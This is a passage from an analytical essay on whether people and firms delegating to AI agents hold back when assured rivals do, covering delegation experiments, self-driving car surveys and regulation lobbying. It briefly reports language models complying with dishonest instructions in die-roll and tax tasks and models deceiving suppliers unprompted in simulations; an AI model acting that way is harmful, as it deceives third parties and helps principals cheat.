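A rough calculation shows how many free riders it would take to make pledges unreliable. Suppose everyone makes a pledge, and conditional cooperators keep theirs 94 per cent of the time and free riders 10 per cent, as in Charness's experiments in which the message came first. Pledges are then reliable enough for a chain with m = 4 only if fewer than about a third of the principals are free riders. Free riders made up 22 to 30 per cent of the European participants in the public goods experiments, so pledges would be just reliable enough. In the sequential prisoner's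 dilemmas of Baader and colleagues, about half of the strategies were to defect whatever the other player did. At that rate, people would keep only about 52 per cent of their pledges, and even conditional cooperators would have no reason to believe one another.

Higher stakes make this worse by turning some conditional cooperators into free riders. A penalty for breaking a pledge would have the opposite effect, as a fine for bluffing does, but the pledge would no longer be cheap talk.

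## Experiments with people who delegate to machines

In the experiments on public goods and promises, participants made their own moves. By contrast, a supermarket chain with a purchasing agent gives instructions once, and the agent bargains with thousands of suppliers. Giving instructions might make the chain either more or less willing to hold back than it would be if it bargained in person. It might also change how the chain responds to rivals' agents, and the claim about missing assurance depends mainly on that response.

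### Programming a car in advance

*Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2019) reports five experiments with 1,225 volunteers that provide much of the evidence that delegation makes people more cooperative. Participants chose whether to run a car's air conditioning for their own comfort or leave it off to help the environment. Some decided as if they were driving, and others programmed an autonomous car to decide for them.

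People who programmed the car turned the air conditioning off more often. According to Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?*, this held wherever participants placed themselves on a scale from selfish to selfless. Carne's *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* describes the later experiments. In one, the effect arose because short-term rewards mattered less to people who were programming. The effect appeared again in another experiment, where participants could reprogram the car during the interaction, and in the last, which used an abstract dilemma unrelated to cars.

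Gratch says in *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (USC Institute for Creative Technologies, 2019) that earlier work on human intermediaries had led the researchers to expect the opposite, that AI representatives might make people more selfish. *Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People's Interests Are Represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) reports four bargaining studies that the same three researchers had run, in which participants also made fairer decisions through an agent than in direct dealings.

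The increase in fairness may have little to do with the machine itself. Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, note that de Melo's team got the same increase when participants stated beforehand what they would do in every possible situation. This is the strategy method, which Fischbacher and colleagues and Baader and colleagues also used. The shares of conditional cooperators and free riders in their experiments may therefore already reflect how people decide when they instruct an agent. If so, we should not expect cooperation to rise further when an agent carries out the decision.

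The mechanism may also apply less to firms. Someone who writes a rule the evening before doesn't feel the discomfort of driving a hot car. But a purchasing manager can see the profit from an invented quote just as clearly when planning next year's budget as when on the phone to a supplier.

### Agents in a collective-risk game

Fernández Domingos and colleagues published the collective-risk experiment mentioned earlier, in which participants chose one of five agents to play for them. Six players start with 40 units of money each. In each of ten rounds, a player gives 0, 2 or 4 units to a common account. If the account reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, there is a 90 per cent chance that everyone loses it all.

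A player who gives 2 units a round contributes a fair share of 20. The expected final payoffs from giving that share or nothing are:

| Total given by the other five | Player gives 20 | Player gives nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 100, their fair shares | 20 | 4 |
| 120, enough without the player | 20 | 40 |

A player does better by giving a fair share if the others give exactly theirs, but worse if they give nothing. This part of the game is therefore an assurance game even for people who care only about money. In the last row, though, players have a reason to leave the giving to others.

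| Who played | Groups | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| People, for themselves | 12 | 67% |
| Agents chosen from the five on offer | 15 | 87% |
| Agents that participants configured | 8 | 88% |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 69% |

Thirteen of the 15 groups with chosen agents succeeded, compared with eight of the 12 groups of people. With so few groups, chance would produce a gap at least this unusual more than a third of the time even if delegation made no difference (p = 0.36 on Fisher's exact test, calculated from those counts).

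Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that an agent works as a commitment device, because once the game starts its owner can't give in to temptation or stop contributing out of anger at the others. This fits the results, but a commitment that only the owner knows about can't reassure the other players. Participants also chose their agents before seeing any play, so they could not have gained confidence from how the other players' agents behaved.

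The agents that participants configured themselves fit the claim less well. Each agent compared what the other five had given in the previous round with a threshold that its owner had set. A reciprocal agent gives more when the others have given a lot, as a conditional cooperator does, while a compensating agent gives more when they have given too little. Of the 48 participants, 41 per cent configured compensating agents and only 10 per cent configured reciprocal ones, so most of the participants in these two groups responded to others in the direction opposite to conditional cooperation.

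Compensating makes sense when a group needs a fixed total, but Fernández Domingos and colleagues regard it as mostly selfish, since the player is happy to let others contribute. Similarly, in a market where suppliers keep trusting buyers as long as most are honest, a chain that was sure of its rivals' honesty might conclude that it could bluff without ending that trust.

Participants also misjudged how much the agents contributed. In the mixed groups that missed the target, 80 per cent of the people thought that humans had contributed more than the agents, though the agents had contributed very slightly more. There were only 15 such people. But if owners generally expect other people's agents to be greedier than they are, some conditional cooperators will refuse to hold back in markets where restraint would have left them better off.

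Most participants said afterwards that they would rather play the game themselves next time. This preference was weaker among those who had configured their own agent.

### Instructions to cheat

People behave much worse when the task offers a chance to lie. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants reported the result of a die roll and earned more money for higher reports. About 95 per cent of those who reported the roll themselves were honest, compared with about three quarters of those who wrote rules telling a machine what to report for each roll. When participants only had to set the machine's goal on a scale from accuracy to profit, without ever telling it to lie, fewer than one in five chose honesty.

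In further studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, either for a person or for a language model. They did not consistently request more cheating from the models than from people, but the models carried out most of the fully dishonest requests, while the human agents refused most of them. The same happened in a tax task, where participants could earn more by under-reporting income. Explicit prohibitions tailored to the task reduced the models' compliance with dishonest requests but usually didn't eliminate it.

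A human purchasing officer who refuses to invent quotes is a second source of restraint, in addition to the employer's own conscience. A model that complies with whatever its principal asks doesn't provide that restraint, so the laboratory would have to train it to refuse. The models in these studies are now old, but newer ones deceived suppliers in Andon Labs' simulations without anyone telling them to.

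Earlier research on human intermediaries found similar results. Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which principals could divide money themselves or choose another person to do it. Principals tended to choose the people who gave away the least, and they used delegation to shift responsibility for the result.

In *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020) asked 741 people to imagine negotiating over something important, such as a car or a house, and to rate 17 tactics from 1 (would never authorise it) to 7 (certainly would). One tactic was to exaggerate how good one's alternatives are, which is close to what the supermarket's agent does when it invents a competing quote.

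Half the participants imagined doing the negotiating themselves, and half imagined programming an agent to do it. The second group was more willing to approve of deception, averaging 4.17 compared with 3.86 on a score that combines outright misrepresentation, withholding information and putting on negative emotions. A follow-up with 173 people found a similar gap, 4.00 compared with 3.74, but it was not statistically significant.

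Participants with negotiating experience approved of more deception than novices did when they imagined bargaining in person. When they imagined bargaining through an agent, the difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant, mainly because novices became more permissive. This is discouraging for consumer agents, whose owners will often be people who rarely bargain.

### Why delegation works in both directions

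*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* by Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) lists the effect of delegation on cooperation and honesty as an open question. But the experiments differ in so many ways that their results need not contradict each other.

Köbis and colleagues kept the die-roll task the same while varying how people gave instructions, and the method clearly mattered. De Melo's programmers had to specify what the car would do, and the configurable agents in the collective-risk game needed an exact contribution for each situation. Someone who wants a selfish agent has to spell out the selfishness in such an interface, but can leave it to the machine when the interface is a scale from accuracy to profit. Explicit wording doesn't fully solve the problem, though, since Mell and colleagues described each deceptive tactic plainly and people still approved of more deception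 by an agent.

The tasks also differ. Turning on the air conditioning deceives nobody, and the temptation to do it comes from a passing discomfort, so deciding in advance can remove it. Many people find lying itself unpleasant, and delegating to an agent spares them that. Honesty in the die-roll task was also already 95 per cent, which left delegation little room to improve it.

The supermarket model can represent both effects. Suppose programming in advance reduces the gain a principal feels from aggression, g, while handing over the act reduces its dislike of aggression, m. A principal with m = 4 and g = 3 is a conditional cooperator, because m exceeds g. If delegation halves the dislike to 2 and leaves the felt gain at 3, the principal becomes a free rider. If delegation also halves the felt gain, to 1.5, the principal remains a conditional cooperator. No experiment has measured both changes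 in the same people.

Most users of today's agents will probably type something like "get me the best price", which is closer to setting a goal than to writing rules. More users might be willing to restrain their agents if a marketplace asked each of them, "May your agent invent competing offers?", and this would be easy to test.

### Whether principals respond to others' agents

A change in average honesty shifts the mix of principals, but it doesn't show whether they would hold back if others did. The last experiment by Mell and colleagues gives the most direct evidence on that. Its 190 participants were told that they had just bought negotiating software, and were asked which tactics it should use. They then spent ten minutes negotiating over 20 items with an agent that supposedly belonged to someone else, and could revise their instructions before their own agent went to work.

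Half the opposing agents were fair and proposed balanced deals from the start. The others were tough, demanding nearly everything and conceding slowly. Some were polite and some rude, but none of them lied or hid information. Mell, Lucas and Gratch, in *Welcome to the Real World*, had published results from the same experiment in 2018, with separate figures for each kind of tactic:

| Approval on a scale of 1 to 7 | Met a tough agent: before | After | Met a fair agent: before | After |
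|---|---|---|---|---|
| All deceptive tactics | 4.10 | 4.32 | 4.30 | 3.99 |
| Misrepresentation | 3.63 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 3.84 |
| Negative emotion | 3.59 | 3.99 | 3.93 | 3.50 |

People who met a tough agent became more willing to let their own agent deceive, relative to people who met a fair one (p = 0.02 for the difference between the two changes). On the combined score, the fall after fair agents was significant by itself, but the rise after tough agents was not. Rudeness made no reliable difference, so participants were responding to how the other agent bargained rather than to its manners.

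This looks like conditional restraint. Participants expected their own agent to face other people, so they weren't simply retaliating against the one who had been tough with them. They may have concluded that agents in this market are generally aggressive. But they may also have learned that tough tactics earn more points, since tough agents earned about 37 and fair ones 32. Mell and colleagues report that the effect remained after they controlled for points earned. This is evidence against revenge for a bad deal, but people may still have copied a tactic that seemed to work.

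The evidence for the effect is also weaker than the significance test suggests. By chance, the people who later met tough agents began with lower scores than the others, so some of the change may only be a return to the average. After the negotiation, the two groups' approval of misrepresentation differed by 0.25, which is about one standard error, as implied by the published figures. A larger independent replication would be useful.

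Even taken at face value, the result only partly supports the claim about assurance, because a bad experience seems to encourage lying more than a good one discourages it. Meeting a fair and honest agent slightly lowered people's willingness to authorise misrepresentation, from 3.96 to 3.84, while meeting a tough one raised it by almost half a point.

The tough agents hadn't lied, but their hard bargaining made their opponents more willing to deceive. A rule that stopped rivals' agents from lying but still let them open with outrageous demands might therefore reassure people less than its designers hoped.

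In the fourth of de Melo's car experiments, Carne reports, participants adjusted their programs according to how their counterparts had behaved, which is further evidence that experience matters. This finding is valuable because it concerns actual choices in a social dilemma, whereas Mell and colleagues measured what people said they would authorise. Together with the experiment on reprogramming, it suggests that planning ahead makes principals more cooperative, but not unconditionally, since they revise their plans when others give them reason to.

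#### When one member of the group is a machine

Principals might respond to people but not to software. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, tested this with 236 online participants, who played ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of three people and one bot. The experimenters told some groups that the bot was an AI and let others believe it was a person. The bot gave everything, gave nothing, or matched the group's previous average.

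Participants saw only the group's total and their own earnings. They gave more after rounds in which the others had given more, and the label made no detectable difference. A formal equivalence test found that average contributions in the two conditions were within 5 tokens of each other, out of an endowment of 100. Participants correctly estimated that the others had given about 41 tokens.

This suggests that a guarantee about conduct could work even when it covers a machine's conduct. But these participants played for themselves, and people made up most of each group. Mutzner and colleagues cite experiments by Makovi and others in which cooperation was lower when participants believed that all their partners were machines. This "machine penalty" may depend on how the machines behave, since *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports that language-model agents closed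 the gap when they acted fairly, but not when they acted selfishly or altruistically. The penalty for being known as a bot also matters for disclosure laws.

Surprisingly, groups with a bot that gave everything contributed only slightly more than groups with a bot that gave nothing. We can't tell why from the statistical model, because it controls for how much the others gave in the previous round, which is the main way a bot would influence people. But the raw averages for the different bots also largely overlap. Token for token, people's own previous contribution predicted their next one twice as strongly as the others' contributions did. Habit may therefore slow both the loss of restraint and its return once rivals become honest.

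### When a rival's agent helps

Delegation by one principal doesn't always hurt the others. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player had different, private values for the colours. On each turn, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined.

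Participants played three games, each with a different kind of help from a language model. An adviser suggested moves, a coach commented on the player's own ideas, and a delegate acted for the player. Players chose on every turn whether to use the help. Only access to the delegate significantly raised a group's total gains. When some players used it, counterparts playing without help also gained 21.6 per cent more.

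Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the offers. The model found swaps that benefited both sides, while people with an adviser or a coach often changed or ignored its suggestions. Yet 44 per cent of participants preferred the adviser and only 19 per cent the delegate.

Unlike in the supermarket case, a principal in such a market needs no assurance before a rival delegates, because the rival's agent makes both of them better off. Players exchanged structured offers and could not invent competing quotes, so the game provides little evidence about agents that can profit from deceit. It does show that an agent can be better at bargaining and also benefit those who face it, at least when honest trades are available.

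### No guarantee about rivals

Participants in these experiments were never told, before they gave their final instructions, that their rivals' agents were bound to behave well. Those in the collective-risk game chose their agents without knowing which ones the others had picked. Those in the die-roll task had no rivals. Participants who revised their programs in de Melo's experiments, or their tactics in the one by Mell and colleagues, knew how others had behaved but not how they would behave next.

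Past experience is a weak substitute for a guarantee. Suppose a principal considers every possible share of restrained agents equally likely. It should put the chance that the next agent will be restrained at two thirds after meeting one restrained agent, and at one third after meeting one aggressive agent. In the supermarket model, a chain with m = 4 has a critical belief of two thirds, so meeting one restrained agent would only make it indifferent between restraint and aggression. A chain that needs more assurance would still choose aggression, though it would choose restraint if it were certain that its rivals would too.

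The effect of meeting a fair agent may therefore have been small because many participants were conditional cooperators who needed more than ten minutes of fair dealing to feel safe, or because many were free riders whom no proof would have persuaded. The published averages can't distinguish between these explanations, but the test proposed earlier would.

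## Surveys on self-driving cars that sacrifice their passengers

Self-driving cars are a good place to look for evidence on assurance because governments already inspect cars and could require all of them to behave alike. Suppose ten pedestrians step in front of a self-driving car that is too close to stop. The car can drive on and kill them, or swerve into a barrier and kill its owner, who is the only passenger. A car that swerves is a restrained agent because it sacrifices its owner to save others, and a car that always protects its passengers is an aggressive one. Owners give up far more for restraint here than in de Melo's experiments on programming cars, where they gave up only some cool air.

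### Six surveys

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reported six online surveys, which *Science* published the following year. All the respondents lived in the United States and received 25 cents each. The self-sacrificing car in these surveys minimises deaths, even if its own passengers die.

| Study | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
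| 2 | 451 | Should the car sacrifice its passenger to save between 1 and 100 pedestrians? | 23% approved if it saved one, and more approved as the number rose |
| 3 | 259 | How likely are you to buy each car, if a family member rides with you? | Median of 19 out of 100 for the self-sacrificing car, 50 for the protective car |
| 4 | 267 | How would you divide 100 points among different types of car? | Median for the self-sacrificing car: 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars, 33 for one's own |
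| 5 | 376 | Should the law enforce the sacrifice? | Average agreement below the midpoint in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | How likely are you to buy a self-driving car with and without such a regulation? | Median of 21 with it, 59 without it |

Even when respondents imagined a family member beside them in the car, they rated the sacrifice above the midpoint of the morality scale on average. Support for a law requiring it was much weaker, averaging about 40 out of 100 in the most favourable scenario of Study 5, where the car's software could save ten people. Support for government regulation was similar in Study 6 when respondents imagined riding alone.

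### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

Bonnefon and colleagues call this pattern "the classic signature of a social dilemma", in which everyone is tempted to free-ride. The results of Study 4 fit a prisoner's dilemma well, since respondents gave the self-sacrificing car half their points when considering other people's cars but only a third when considering their own. However, a conditional cooperator who doubted that others would buy such cars could have divided the points the same way, so the answers don't show which car people would choose if they were sure that everyone else's would be self-sacrificing.

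Study 6 comes closest to that situation, because a regulation would bind other people's cars too. If a lack of assurance were the main obstacle, a regulation should make people more willing to buy a self-sacrificing car. The fall from 59 to 21 is not a good test of this, because it compares a regulated car with an unregulated one, which respondents could assume would protect them. A fairer comparison is with the self-sacrificing car in Study 3, which nobody was obliged to buy. Its median was 19, almost the same as the 21 under regulation. This comparison is rough, because the two studies used different people and somewhat different scenarios, but it shows no sign that binding everyone made the self-sacrificing car more attractive.

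The opposition to regulation is puzzling on either reading, since players in both games should vote for a rule that binds everyone. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude from their surveys that people seem to agree that everyone would be better off with self-sacrificing cars. But someone can call a sacrifice moral and still believe that their own family would be safer if all cars protected their passengers, in which case they aren't in either game. Others may have disliked the idea of a government deciding who dies.

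### What the surveys did not ask

None of the six studies asked respondents whether they would accept a car that would sacrifice its passengers if every other car on the road were certain to do the same. In Study 6, respondents had to work out for themselves that the regulation would also protect them from other people's cars, and the scenarios showed them only as passengers.

People could also refuse to buy any self-driving car. Someone who turns down a regulated car may prefer to keep driving themselves rather than buy a protective one. A conditional cooperator might choose the self-sacrificing car over the protective one and still like neither.

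Refusing a self-driving car that might sacrifice its passengers could be dangerous. Bonnefon and colleagues cite an estimate that self-driving cars could eliminate up to 90 per cent of traffic accidents. Suppose they reduce a person's risk of dying on the road by that much, and that one in a hundred of the remaining deaths is a deliberate sacrifice. A person who keeps driving avoids a risk of being sacrificed equal to 0.1 per cent of their current risk of dying on the road, but gives up a 90 per cent reduction in that current risk. This is why Bonnefon and colleagues warn that requiring cars to make such sacrifices could cause more deaths than it prevents, if it delays the adoption of safer cars.

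A better survey would adapt the test proposed earlier for sellers. Respondents would choose between a self-sacrificing car, a protective car and no self-driving car, given different shares of self-sacrificing cars on the road. People who refuse both cars would need a reason other than assurance to accept one, such as proof that it is safer than driving themselves. Users of AI agents can similarly opt out, since a seller who dislikes the rules for agents can bargain in person.

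### Personal and mandatory settings

Some philosophers have proposed letting each passenger decide. *Achieving Ethical Algorithmic Behaviour in the Internet-of-Things* (2019) describes an "ethical knob" with which passengers would set how their car resolves such dilemmas. In 2017 Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued that personal settings would create a prisoner's dilemma. They wanted the state instead to require every car to minimise harm to all those affected, and claimed that this would be in everyone's interest.

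Pan (2022), in *Autonomous cars*, a set of slides on their argument, gives their example of three people in two cars. On average, 1.5 people die if both cars are selfish, and one dies if both minimise harm. These figures follow if two people ride in one car and one in the other, each person is equally likely to be the one riding alone, and a crash must kill everyone in one of the cars. Either car is equally likely to be the one that decides which. The same assumptions give the risk to one of the three, whom Gogoll and Müller call Johanna:

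| Johanna's risk of death in the crash | Her car minimises harm | Her car protects her |
|---|---|---|
| **Everyone else's car minimises harm** | 33% | 17% |
| **Everyone else's car protects its passengers** | 67% | 50% |

Johanna is safer with the protective setting in both rows, but her risk is 50 per cent if every car uses that setting and only 33 per cent if every car minimises harm. As Gogoll and Müller say, this is a prisoner's dilemma.

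Assurance is also unlikely to work in this example. In the supermarket model, a fixed dislike of aggression could make a chain a conditional cooperator only because bluffing was worth more against a bluffing rival than against an honest one. For Johanna, the selfish setting is worth the same 17 percentage points in both rows. Her choice therefore depends only on whether her dislike of that setting outweighs the benefit, and a guarantee that others will hold back won't change it.

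Inequity aversion could still make Johanna a conditional cooperator. If only her car is selfish, her risk is 17 per cent and each of the others faces 50 per cent. By the earlier formula, she would give up this advantage if her β were above 0.5. That is slightly above the highest threshold in the experiment by Baader and colleagues, where about three in ten people returned cooperation.

Gogoll and Müller also make a claim that sounds more like conditional cooperation. Bracanović reports in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* that they expect people who start with a moral setting to eventually realise that selfish people are taking advantage of them, and then switch. In the example, other people's selfishness doubles the risk to a harm-minimising Johanna from 33 to 67 per cent, but switching to a selfish setting would reduce her risk by no more than before. If she switched then, it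 would have to be because she resented the unfairness or had only just noticed the benefit.

#### Objections to a mandatory setting

The claim that a mandate serves everyone assumes that people are equally likely to occupy each seat. Under the mandatory setting, someone who always travels alone would die in every such crash, compared with half of them if both cars were selfish. Someone who always travels with a child would never die. Lone commuters therefore have a selfish reason to vote against the mandate, unless they expect to spend enough time in fuller cars or among groups of pedestrians.

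Bracanović objects to both personal and mandatory settings. He expects personal settings to be mostly selfish and cites a poll in which 64 per cent of participants would have sacrificed a child to save themselves. He argues that a mandatory setting takes a moral decision away from people when it matters most and uses those it sacrifices merely as a means of saving others. He doesn't think a democratic vote would remove this objection, any more than a referendum can settle whether capital punishment is right.

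He also argues that utilitarians should worry about side effects. He compares the cars to the philosopher John Harris's "survival lottery", in which a computer picks healthy people at random and doctors kill them to save two or more patients with their organs. Even if the lottery saved lives overall, people would live in fear of it. The reluctance to buy regulated cars in Study 6 suggests that some passengers might feel a similar dread, but whether they would is an empirical question.

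Bracanović prefers cars with no rules for choosing one life over another. This would also stop owners from competing to protect themselves, as long as makers could not add such rules and sell them as a safety feature. The state would still have to ban these rules in every car, but without requiring cars to sacrifice anyone.

### Imagining oneself as a pedestrian

Respondents who saw themselves only as passengers may have overlooked that a rule would also protect them as pedestrians. In *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, a commentary on the six surveys, Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2017) pointed out that anyone who buys a car is also a pedestrian, and suggested that the conflict between people's moral judgements and their purchases might disappear if the scenarios described both the passenger's and the pedestrian's position.

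Martin, Kusev and van Schaik, in *Autonomous Vehicles*, tested this in three experiments with 300 people each. Some participants read that they were the only passenger in the car, while others read that they could be either the passenger or one of the ten pedestrians. In the first two experiments, participants had to divide all of an imaginary £50,000 budget between a car that would swerve and one that would stay on course.

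| Average spending when the scenario involved the participant | Self-sacrificing car | Protective car |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, passenger only | £19,980 | £30,020 |
| First experiment, passenger or pedestrian | £40,013 | £9,987 |
| Second experiment, passenger only | £22,013 | £27,987 |
| Second experiment, passenger or pedestrian | £39,180 | £10,820 |

People who read only about being a passenger spent more on the protective car, which matches the result of the American surveys. But when the passenger was a stranger, participants spent about £11,000 more on the car that would sacrifice the passenger. Mentioning the pedestrian's position reversed the preference for the protective car, and it no longer mattered whether the passenger was the participant or a stranger. In the third experiment, mentioning it also made people more willing to buy and ride in the car that would sacrifice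 its passengers than the protective one, even with a family member on board.

These effects are large, but they don't show that buyers would choose restrained cars if they knew that other cars were restrained. When Johanna is on foot, the car that might hit her usually belongs to someone else, so the car she buys doesn't protect her. In a scenario where she might be either passenger or pedestrian, and the same car determines what happens to her either way, she is effectively choosing a rule for all cars. Participants favoured the rule that saves more people, but a free rider would do the same and still buy a car that protects its passengers. The result does help explain the puzzling opposition to regulation, some of which may have come from people considering only the passenger's side.

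Martin and colleagues describe a related 2019 experiment by Huang, Greene and Bazerman. It was based on the philosophical idea of a "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose rules without knowing who they will be. Participants answered purely out of self-interest. They read that they would have a one in ten chance of dying if the law made the car swerve, and a nine in ten chance if it made the car stay on course. Most chose swerving, and their later moral judgements also shifted towards it.

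Martin and colleagues object that swerving gave participants the better odds of survival in that experiment. They say their own experiment gave participants even odds of being a passenger or a pedestrian, so self-interest favoured neither car. But the scenario they quote doesn't state any odds. A participant who counted the people in it would conclude that they were ten times as likely to be a pedestrian, and could have preferred the self-sacrificing car out of self-interest alone.

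### Other countries and smaller risks

The Moral Machine, a website that asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare, drew more than two million participants. Most preferred to save the larger group, which confirms that this moral judgement extends well beyond the American samples. However, their choices don't reveal which car they would buy.

A German survey, Krügel and Uhl's *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (2022), found less conflict between morality and self-interest. It replaced certain death with a small risk. Participants saw a self-driving car between two other vehicles and could move it left or right in 99 steps. A crash was least likely in the middle. Moving the car away from one vehicle made a collision with that vehicle less likely but raised the overall risk of a crash. Any collision would kill everyone in the vehicles involved.

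On average, participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it. They moved it about as far when they imagined riding in the self-driving car themselves, which meant accepting a higher risk of their own death to protect others. In a follow-up, most people correctly identified the middle position as the safest for the passenger, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the result. But when participants imagined being passengers, they moved the car only about 8 of the 99 steps further for an imbalance of five against one than for equal numbers. Krügel and Uhl excluded more than half of the 4,104 people who began the survey because they failed the control questions.

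Participants accepted this extra risk without any guarantee about other cars, likely because many people will accept a small risk for strangers' safety whatever others do. Similarly, cooperation in the sequential prisoner's dilemma was more common when defection paid less. In the surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues, protecting strangers meant certain death for the passenger, which few people can be expected to accept.

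Small risks are also closer to what real cars deal with. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* argues that self-driving cars make a series of decisions under uncertainty and rarely, if ever, face a single choice between known deaths. Passengers' interests still conflict with other people's, though, because, as Krügel and Uhl point out, every manoeuvre in ordinary traffic shifts risk from some road users to others, such as when a car leaves a cyclist more or less room. A car without ethics settings would also shift risk, though its maker might never have considered how to divide it.

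### What regulators and makers have done

Germany has regulated these choices more than most countries have. An ethics commission appointed by its transport ministry reported in 2017 that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. But the commission's members could not agree on when a car may sacrifice one person to save several. They also held that people who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who are not involved.

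The Autonomous Driving Act of 2021 left that question open, neither requiring a car to save the larger number of people nor forbidding it. The act requires self-driving cars to have a system that avoids and reduces harm and gives human life priority over animals and property. If the car can't avoid harming someone, the system may not weigh lives by personal characteristics such as age or sex.

A Mercedes representative said that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first. Under a later decree, issued in 2022, a car that can save its occupants only by endangering other people must not treat those people's protection as less important. This legal minimum is fairly modest, because it stops owners from buying priority over everyone else without making them buy a car that will sacrifice them. It may therefore meet less resistance than the regulation in the American surveys,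 but those surveys did not include such a rule.

No maker appears to offer an ethical knob. In 2025 and 2026, most people who ride in driverless cars do so in taxis run by companies such as Waymo. The company decides how the car behaves once a passenger has chosen to get in. This makes the company the principal that chooses the agent, and it risks lawsuits and lost customers, while passengers risk their lives. It might still favour passengers if they could tell which fleet protected them best, but they can't easily compare the software. Passengers also cross the road in front of these taxis, so they have some interest in the company's restraint towards pedestrians.

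### A lost life and a lost bargain

A user whose agent refuses to invent a competing bid may lose ten dollars, and a chain may lose a contract, but either can recover the money in later deals. A passenger can't recover from a fatal crash, and few would accept a promise of compensation. The American surveys therefore probably understate how many people would use a restrained agent for ordinary bargains, especially since the German participants accepted small risks for strangers. A small firm that could go bankrupt by losing its main customer is in a position closer to the passenger's.

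The two cases also differ in how much it matters what others do. A chain loses more by being honest when its rivals bluff, but Johanna loses no more by choosing restraint when other people's cars put their own passengers first. Even if a survey found that people don't want assurance about other people's cars, competing firms might still want it about each other's agents.

The car surveys also don't involve deception. The owner of a car that drives on to protect its passenger can regard the choice as self-defence. An owner whose agent invents a bid can't claim self-defence, and may dislike the lie even when it costs the buyer only ten dollars.

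## The conduct of firms that ask for binding rules

The surveys on self-driving cars recorded what people said about a rule that would bind every car. A firm that asks for a rule can provide better evidence, because outsiders can compare its request with what it does before any rule exists and how it reacts when someone enforces one. In 2026 the leading AI laboratories asked governments to regulate them. The request alone is weak evidence of their motives, since free riders and conditional cooperators would both support a rule that binds everyone. A firm may also want regulation for a reason unrelated to restraint.

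### Three reasons to ask for a rule

A firm may ask for binding rules because it wants assurance, like the supermarket chain with m = 4, which would hold back if it were sure that its rival would too. Or it may be in a prisoner's dilemma, like the chain with m = 1, and accept limits on itself to get limits on its rivals.

A firm that asks for binding rules may also want to hurt its competitors. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a firm can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if the measure hurts its rivals more. The rivals then charge more or produce less, which lets the firm raise its own prices. Suppose that inspections of purchasing agents cost every chain 2 a year, whatever its size. A small competitor that earns only 1 a year has to close, and its customers add 3 a year to a large chain's earnings. The large chain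 is better off by 1 a year, even if no agent would have bluffed without the inspections.

A firm that asks for binding rules can often leave the moral argument to others. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) is named after two groups that support laws closing liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists support them on principle, and bootleggers support them because they remove legal competition for a day. Both kinds of motive can exist within one company. A laboratory's researchers may sincerely fear what they are building while its investors welcome a barrier to new competitors, so evidence that the researchers are sincere doesn't settle why the company lobbies.

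| Why the firm wants the rule | Restraint before any law | Exemptions for small firms | Enforcement against itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance | Holds back once it has proof that rivals do | Accepts them for firms too small to matter | Complies, with little reason to evade |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Does not hold back, even with proof | Accepts them for firms too small to matter | Accepts it in order to bind rivals, then uses loopholes |
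| Raising rivals' costs | Adopts only what costs it little | Opposes them if small firms are the threat | Accepts what it can bear more easily than its rivals |

These predictions overlap, since a firm that keeps racing while it asks for a law could have either of the first two motives. We learn more from how the firm acts when a rival has visibly held back and no law applies. A firm that makes a large sacrifice alone, without proof that others are holding back, fits none of the three rows well, because it evidently didn't need assurance for that much restraint.

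A firm may also back a weak law to prevent a stronger one, as Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) warn in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*. In their example, campaigners wanted to stop the police from using facial recognition, but Washington state instead passed a Microsoft-backed law that provided for optional audits. A firm with this motive should want a national law that stops states from going further.

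### Cigarette advertising on American television

American cigarette makers once spent most of their advertising money on television and radio. The companies said that advertising only moved smokers between brands. If so, they were in a prisoner's dilemma, because each gained by advertising, whatever the others did, but all would have saved money by stopping together.

In 1967 the Federal Communications Commission worsened the dilemma by ruling that stations carrying cigarette advertisements must also give airtime to warnings about smoking. Two years later Joseph Cullman, the chairman of Philip Morris, told a Senate subcommittee on the industry's behalf that the companies were ready to stop advertising on television and radio. They wanted protection from antitrust law first, since competitors who agree not to advertise risk prosecution under the Sherman Act. Congress instead banned the broadcast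 advertisements from 2 January 1971.

The companies showed little restraint in the meantime. Philip Morris ran a Virginia Slims commercial on *The Tonight Show* in the last minutes before the ban. Broadcasters, not cigarette makers, challenged the law in court, as they stood to lose the advertising revenue.

According to the Federal Trade Commission, spending on cigarette advertising and promotion fell from about $360 million in 1970 to about $250 million in 1971. By 1975 it had passed its 1970 level, as the companies exploited a loophole the way firms in a prisoner's dilemma do, by moving their money to magazines, billboards and sponsorship.

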